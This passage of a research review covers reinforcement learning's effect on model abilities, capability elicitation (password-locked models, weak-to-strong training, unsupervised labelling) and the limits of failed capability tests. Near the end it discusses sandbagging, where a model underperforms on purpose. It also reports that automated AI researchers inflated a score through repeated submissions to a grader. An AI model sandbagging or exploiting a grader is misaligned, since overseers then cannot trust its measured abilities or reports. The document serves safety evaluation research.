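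*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 billion weights, got wrong before RL when it always chose the most probable token, but got right afterwards. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the model before RL solved all 29 at least once. This is clear evidence that RL drew out an existing ability, but the problems were easy cases, since a single sampled answer was already right 23.5% of the time on average.

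Some of what RL teaches is only how to present an answer. In the same study, a post-trained Qwen2.5 model had to put its answers between particular tags for the grader to accept them. A short period of RL raised its use of the tags from 9% to 53% and its graded accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%. The team then took the model from before this RL and added to its activations the directions that RL had strengthened. This raised its graded accuracy to 19.2% without changing its weights. The share of right answers regardless of format had changed much less. But a further 2,000 steps of training raised that share from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the answers themselves.

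### Putting known skills together

If a base model already solves most of the test problems within a few hundred attempts, RL has little room to create new abilities. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore built a task that no model could have seen before. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They showed Llama 3.1, a post-trained model with 8 billion weights, each function's definition, had it work through examples, and fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. This taught the model to apply each function when given only its name.

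Next they used RL on problems that combine two functions. If func_15 removed vowels and func_16 reversed a string, for example, func_16(func_15("table")) would be "lbt". The reward depended only on the final answer. They trained the model on combinations of functions from one group and tested it on combinations from another.

| Training after the model had learned the functions | Two functions | Three functions |
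|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on four-function problems also rose, from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practised them. The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that knew Countdown's basic steps reached 35% accuracy on a harder version after practising combinations only on strings.

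These percentages alone do not show that the model lacked the ability before RL. It started at about 5% on three-function problems, and if every problem had that success rate, 64 attempts would solve 96% of them. The stronger evidence is that RL substantially raised pass@k on problems where it had been near zero. On problems that the model already solved well, RL mostly made the right answer come up in fewer attempts. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the results of Yue and colleagues reflect a "reranking illusion", in which a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems can hide new skills among the many cases where RL only made existing skills more reliable.

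Llama 3.1 had been trained on a great deal of code, though, and code is full of functions inside functions. RL may have taught it to apply a familiar idea to newly learned functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, avoided this problem by pretraining a transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements, so they knew everything in its training data. After RL with a reward for the final answer only, it solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct answers improved results at first, but the gains then levelled off.

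Not every study of combined skills finds this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026), RL mainly improved the model's first answer. When given many attempts, the model did about as well as it had before RL.

### Does practising single steps help?

In the experiment with strings, RL on single functions barely improved performance on combinations. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on separate skills after RL but in almost all cases could not solve problems that needed two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that the benefit goes mostly in the other direction, with training on combined tasks also improving the single skills.

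Yet Wang and colleagues trained models only on single steps and saw large gains on problems with two to five steps. They attribute these gains to the way the accuracies of individual steps multiply, which can also make steady progress on single digits look like a sudden jump in arithmetic. If the steps are independent, raising the accuracy of each from 30% to 70% raises the chance of getting five in a row right from 0.24% to about 17%, without the model learning anything about the longer problem.

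Wang and colleagues tested this with invented systems of arithmetic, including one written in a cipher and one based on knitting instructions. Among the longer problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, 22.6% had a success rate of at least 12.5% afterwards, and the average success rate on these was 60%. The researchers count this as a new capability. But a model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has about a 73% chance of failing all 128, and a 91% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000. The model may therefore have been able to solve some of these problems very occasionally before RL. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had already mastered.

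The two experiments' results probably differ because different things limited the models. The problems in Wang and colleagues' experiment repeat one operation along a row of symbols, so a model that can do each step reliably has little else to learn. In the string experiment, many early errors came from ignoring one of the functions or misunderstanding how the functions fitted together, and practising each function separately did not correct those errors. After RL on combinations, most of the remaining failures (55%) came from getting a single function wrong.

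### Searching through documents

The evidence from more practical tasks is harder to interpret. *KARL* (2026), from Databricks, describes models trained with RL to answer questions by searching large collections of documents. One version practised writing reports from biomedical abstracts. After three rounds of training, the better of its two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Its lead persisted as the number of attempts grew, whereas it should have disappeared if RL had only made good answers more frequent.

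However, sixteen attempts is a small number, since base models in the mathematics experiments often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. The reports also earned partial credit for each required point they covered, so a higher best score shows that a report was more complete, but not necessarily that the earlier model could never solve the problem.

Databricks provides a second piece of evidence, from a version trained to find a person or thing that fits several clues. Before training, the developers set aside the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. After training on other questions, the model solved 37.2% of these at least once. It would have solved some of them without training, because a question with a 2% success rate has about a 72% chance of going unsolved in 16 attempts, and then a 28% chance of being solved in the next 16. But chance should also have made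 the model fail some questions it had always solved, and it failed only 6.4% of those even once. The model had clearly improved, but we can't tell from these figures how many of the newly solved questions it had been unable to solve before training.

Part of the improvement came from RL making the model better at summarising. A long search produces more text than the model can read at once, so the model has to summarise what it has found and continue from the summary. When the trained model wrote these summaries for the starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, the starting model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.54. The model summarises repeatedly during a long search, so a small improvement in this skill can have a large effect, as with Wang and colleagues' single steps. These experiments are also weak evidence about what pretraining provides, because GLM 4.5 Air had already been through post-training and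 could already use tools.

### Whole solutions and component skills

For Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, the question of whether RL creates abilities has no general answer, because it depends on what the model can do beforehand. Qu proposes measuring two things before training starts. One is whether the model ever produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other is whether it can carry out each component skill when someone tells it which step to do and supplies the results of the earlier steps. Since one missing skill can ruin a solution, the measure uses the weakest:

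$$\text{coverage} = \min_j q_j$$

where $q_j$ is the chance of performing step $j$ correctly by itself. If a model can do three steps 99%, 95% and 20% of the time, its coverage is 20%.

When a model has the component skills and sometimes produces whole solutions, Qu expects RL to make such solutions more frequent, which should raise pass@1 much more than pass@k at large $k$. Yue and colleagues' results fit this case. A model that has the skills but almost never combines them is "composition-limited". RL can teach it something new, but only if it happens to produce a few complete solutions during training. A model that lacks one of the skills is "acquisition-limited" and needs other training first. If a model solves problems but fails the tests of their supposed components, Qu would suspect that the tests are flawed, or check whether the model used a shortcut or memorised the answers.

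To try this out, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem called for two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model earned a reward only if every intermediate string was right. Qu gave three small models different amounts of preparation and then the same RL. The table shows their accuracy with one attempt, before and after RL:

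| Preparation | Qwen3, 1.7B | Gemma 3, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The models that had practised F and G separately could do each almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts at each. RL then failed completely for both Qwen models, so having all the component skills was not enough. Gemma did improve with RL. Its training records show that before RL it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and these few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough to get training started.

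*Select and Improve* (2026) had already reported a similar result with chains of algebra problems. RL extended a model's ability to chains of three to five parts if its earlier training had included two-part examples. Without them, RL brought no improvement, although the model could solve each part separately. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who gave their model no combined examples before RL. Qu's account suggests a way to reconcile the two results. Llama 3.1 already solved about 5% of three-function problems, so it must also have solved some of the two-function problems on which it trained, giving RL successes to reward from the beginning.

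*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that the components matter too. A Llama model with 1 billion weights that had learned the component skills before RL reached 36.9% on a zero-shot test, compared with 10.5% for one fine-tuned directly on combined problems. Qu's own results are less clear. Models that had practised only F and then seen 300 combined examples still scored about zero when asked to apply G alone, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions. Testing skills in isolation can therefore miss a skill that the model has in context. Qu also concedes that the experiments do not show that measuring components predicts anything beyond what measuring whole solutions predicts.

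The experiment also used only one artificial task with two operations, three models of at most 1.7 billion weights, and three repetitions of each RL run. Real mathematics problems have many possible solutions and no agreed list of component skills. For such problems, Qu suggests giving the model the first few steps of a known solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. If the model succeeds much more often with this help, it can probably do the later steps but has trouble reaching them.

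### A theory of what is within reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, arrive at a similar division from theory. Many forms of RL maximise the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original probabilities. The best possible result of such training has an exact form, which physicists know from the theory of free energy:

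$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of an answer $y$, $R(y)$ is its reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose right answers get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A success rate of 0.1% becomes 96%, while a success rate of one in a million becomes only 2%. An answer whose original probability is zero stays at zero.

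This explains how a model can appear to gain an ability suddenly when training has only reweighted answers it could already give. But the formula describes the ideal outcome. An actual training run must first sample a correct answer, which is much less likely in the one-in-a-million case than the formula implies.

A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what it can produce within a realistic budget of attempts and computation. They describe four situations, which roughly match Qu's:

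| Before training, the model | Li and Liu | Qu |
|---|---|---|
| Often gives good answers, and the training examples cover them | Demonstration-covered elicitation | Amplification |
| Gives them rarely, but often enough to find by repeated sampling | Tail reweighting | Amplification |
| Almost never gets through the steps needed to reach them | Barrier-crossing discovery | Composition-limited |
| Has nothing suitable for training to reward or copy | Unsupported | Acquisition-limited |

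Li and Liu think training could create a capability only in the last two, and that rewards alone will seldom be enough there. A model that cannot get through the steps may need a search program that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that supply new information. They also argue that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can put new behaviour within reach, so they reject the idea that RL discovers while fine-tuning only imitates. Yue and colleagues' results for the model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 are consistent with this.

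The two schemes differ over what to measure. Li and Liu look only at which answers a model can reach, and they report no experiments. Qu also looks at the component skills, which could help developers decide whether a failing model needs practice at single steps or examples of complete solutions. Neither scheme has a natural boundary between drawing out abilities and creating them. Gemma's handful of successes in 128,000 attempts would count as tail reweighting if that many attempts were allowed, but as barrier-crossing if only 64 were.

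Whether RL creates abilities or draws them out also depends on the training that comes before it. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and others in which applying RL directly to partly pretrained models improved their results with both one attempt and many. Fine-tuning followed by RL mostly increased how often the models gave answers they could already produce. Qu thinks midtraining, which comes between pretraining and post-training, should mainly give models the skills and occasional successes that RL needs.

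## Can an ability be drawn out, or ruled out, before a model has shown it?

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, so it does little to show whether a model that always fails at a task lacks the ability or only doesn't show it. Researchers trying to find out have to use whatever is available, which may be correct examples of the task, examples containing mistakes, or only the questions.

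### Correct demonstrations

The best way to test an elicitation method is to try it on a model that is known to have an ability but doesn't show it. Researchers know of few natural cases, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned models with about 7 billion weights to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the performance of these "password-locked" models without using the password.

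The hidden abilities were writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. For the first three, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. The exam questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is short. One letter out of four conveys at most 2 bits, while a written solution shows in detail what kind of answer the model should give.

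The model quickly got better at explaining mistakes in programs but stayed well below the level that the password produced, apparently because it couldn't imitate the demonstrations well. When the demonstrations came from the same source as the model's password answers, performance rose almost to the full level on every task.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested how far the effect spread. In mathematics, demonstrations from one topic or level of difficulty restored performance on all the others. When a model's programming and mathematics were both locked, demonstrations of one also helped with the other. This usually worked even when each subject had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Results on the exam questions were more mixed, and demonstrations from subjects that had played no part in the locking were not very effective. If the effect also spreads this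 way in real cases, an evaluator who lacks good examples of a hard task may be able to use examples of an easier one.

These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. The models had learned a simple switch, and before that the team had trained most of them to do the task especially well, which probably made the ability easier to draw out. To see how much this mattered, the team trained tiny transformers on a toy task with the password in their data from the start. These networks could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as networks that had learned the lock through fine-tuning.

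### A weaker teacher

Good demonstrations are scarce for tasks that people cannot do well. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often remained far below their own hidden performance. Safety tests that rely on a weaker model's demonstrations may underestimate a newer model in the same way. Anthropic had used such a test on Claude 3, fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to check for dangerous capabilities.

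Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied weak teachers systematically. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger base model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, and took its score as the ceiling. The result is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

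$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when the teacher was not far behind the student. Students did worst at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, where they usually recovered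 about 10%.

A student can beat its teacher because pretraining has already given it some grasp of the task, so it may find the right answers easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less often with their teachers' mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. With longer training, though, students began to copy the mistakes. To counter this, the team added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answer, even when the label disagreed. On the language tasks, this raised the share of the performance gap that the largest student recovered, when trained by the weakest teacher, from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method did not work on every task. For chess, training a series of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped more.

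A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), reaches compatible conclusions. The teacher needs reasonable accuracy and well-calibrated confidence, and the student should not train for too long on the teacher's labels.

The abilities needed for the language tasks may also have been unusually easy to draw out. People do such tasks well, and GPT-4's pretraining text contained many examples of them doing so. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and warn that abilities beyond any human's may be harder to draw out. On many of the tasks, prompting the largest models with five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, so there was little ability left for a weak teacher to draw out.

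In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic used AI to search for better methods. The teacher model had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods for predicting which chatbot replies people preferred, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five more days, recovered 97%.

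The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and each score revealed something about the labels. The 97% therefore overstates what a weak teacher can achieve alone. The methods' results on other tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking code. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made results on code worse.

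### No labels at all

For some questions nobody can supply even weak labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label the examples themselves and then fine-tuned the models on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for labels that fit together. Suppose that the examples are solutions to school mathematics problems, and the possible labels are "true" and "false". If the labels follow a concept that the model has learned, such as correctness, the model can predict each label from all the others. It cannot do this with arbitrary labels. The method therefore gives a set of labels $D$ the score

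$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; I(D)$$

where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as true. Without the second term, the search could settle on calling everything true, which is perfectly predictable.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with about eight examples labelled at random. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with its first mistakes.

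Wen and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned on these labels with the same models fine-tuned on labels from outside:

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from people) |
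| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

People labelled only about 60% of the blog posts correctly, so on that task the method drew out an ability that human labels could not have taught. Some of these public test questions may have been in the models' pretraining data, which could make the models' own labels look better than they would on new material. The team therefore also tried the method on new data, training a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant without human labels. Another Anthropic model scored it about as high on average as a version trained with Anthropic's ordinary human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code.

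The method can find only a concept that is already prominent in the model. To demonstrate this, the team invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it the preference. The method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. Such methods succeed when the pretrained model's predictions are close to the process that produced the true answers, and no pretrained model predicts that a poem is good because it mentions the sun.

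A more worrying failure occurs when the labels fit together but follow the wrong concept. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests to provoke this failure in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several kinds of probe and, in place of internal coherence maximization, a method that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous answers. In one test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were true. Almost all of them produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the truth. In another, a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.

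The methods also did poorly at finding malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in practice. The exception was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. With a 70-billion-weight model, it ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With an 8-billion-weight model, it did so only 67% of the time. Labels for a very easy task are therefore sometimes more useful than no labels. Without correct labels for the real task, nobody would notice that a method had failed.

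### Forecasting an ability

Elicitation works only on a model that already has the ability or nearly has it. Developers would also like to know whether their next, larger model will have it. On many tests, models do no better than chance until their pretraining loss falls to a certain point, and then their accuracy starts to rise. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning on the task makes the rise begin earlier, in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it begin earlier still.

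This makes it possible to forecast the starting point for a model with no fine-tuning. Suppose that accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on thousands of examples, at 2.1 after a thousand, and at 2.0 after a few hundred. Extending the trend down to the handful of examples in a prompt might give 1.8. The researchers fitted the curve

$$\text{accuracy} = A \max\big(E(D) - L,\, 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{a} + C$$

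where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, $E(D)$ is the loss at which accuracy starts to rise, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data.

The team fitted the forecasting method to copies of a model with 3 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. When prompted, these copies did little or no better than chance. The team then used models with 7 and 13 billion weights to find where accuracy actually started to rise. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of that point (a nat is about 1.44 bits). By leaving out the later copies, they measured how far ahead the method could forecast. It could forecast models trained with about four times as much computation for a broad exam and school word problems, but only about twice as much for tests of common sense and grammar.

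That covers a modest increase in size, whereas developers had used models with a thousandth of the computation to predict improvements in abilities that models already showed. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Llama 2 would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights, but the largest version has 70 billion, so they could not check. They also could not tell whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or speeds up its formation, though the forecast does not depend on which is true.

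Another approach uses the order in which abilities appear. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of open models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The team recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the orders for every pair of models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Models learned to copy text first, then to change it in simple ways, and later to recall facts and translate.

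Models usually learned a combined task no earlier than its parts, but in 22 of 76 cases they learned it before at least one of them. The models learned tasks in a similar order when success meant passing a fixed threshold, but agreed much less when it meant reaching a given fraction of each model's own best score. The fixed threshold is probably more meaningful, because a weak model can reach most of its own best score while still being bad at the task.

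Liu and colleagues then predicted the whole learning curve of a combined task without testing the model on that task during training. For each task, they averaged the model's activations just before it gave a correct answer. Tasks with similar averages tended to have similar learning curves, so the team estimated the missing curve from those of the most similar tasks. The predictions had an average $R^2$ of 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. Here $R^2$ measures whether the predicted and actual curves have the same shape, so a prediction that was always 20 points too low could still score 1. The predicted accuracy was off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points, and the error grew considerably when the team predicted from simple tasks alone.

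This method cannot yet predict an ability before a model has shown it. It uses activations only from correct answers, so the model must already have succeeded at the task. It also uses other tasks' curves from the same stretch of training, so it fills in a missing curve rather than extending one into later training. The team left out tasks on which accuracy hardly changed, mostly ones that involved reversing a word, which the models almost never learned. The results therefore do not show whether the method could have predicted those failures.

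### What a failed test rules out

Suppose that a model fails all 300 attempts at a task. If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

so with 95% confidence the success rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of failures, which means that a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them.

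A success rate below 1% may still matter. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. This is dangerous if the user can tell which attempt worked, as someone breaking into a computer usually can.

The calculation also assumes independent attempts, but repeated attempts at the same few problems are not independent evidence about other problems. If a model can reliably solve one in twenty problems of a certain kind, and an evaluator makes 30 attempts at each of ten problems, there is a 60% chance that the model can solve none of the ten. All 300 attempts would then fail, although the model's true success rate on problems of this kind is 5%. To support a claim about a whole kind of task, an evaluator needs many different problems as well as many attempts.

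Even with perfect sampling, the bound applies only to the prompt, tools and method used in the test. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A reasonable prompt can't itself supply the capability, so it could ask the model to translate like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, failed tests can never quite rule out a capability, since someone may still find a better prompt. The definition also doesn't cover what fine-tuning could bring out, which matters when users can fine-tune the model.

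A model's measured ability can depend heavily on the method used to draw it out. *ELICIT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model Mistral scored 2.6% on mathematics with a plain prompt, but 21.3% when the researchers added to its activations a set of numbers recorded earlier from prompts with worked examples. An evaluator who had made 300 attempts with the plain prompt would have concluded, with 95% confidence, that the success rate was below about 5%. That limit would have been correct for the plain prompt but far too low for the same weights with the added numbers.

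Wen and colleagues found a similar case in the 2025 Anthropic experiments. They first tested the Llama base models with a prompt that Anthropic had optimised for its own base models, and accuracy was often no better than guessing. After fine-tuning on labels they had generated themselves, the same models reached 77% on the mathematics solutions and 91% on the common misconceptions, without any correct labels from outside.

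In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tried one of the best methods from the automated search on Claude Sonnet 4. The method treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence and corrects them using the strong model's own leanings. Those leanings were too faint to correct much, so the score rose by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suspected that they had elicited the leanings badly, because they had asked the model for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. They therefore reported the result as inconclusive and named the methods they had not tried.

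A model may also change after outside evaluators test it. Outsiders tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, and a failure by that version would not have ruled out success by the much stronger later one. If a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, its failure under ordinary prompting is especially weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

Evaluators can use password-locked models to judge how much it means when a method fails to draw out an ability. Before relying on the method, they can hide a comparable ability behind a password in a copy of the model and see whether colleagues who don't know the password can recover it with that method. If the colleagues fail, the method's failure on the original model is hardly evidence that the ability is absent. If they succeed, it is stronger evidence, although a natural ability may be harder to reach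 than one behind a password.
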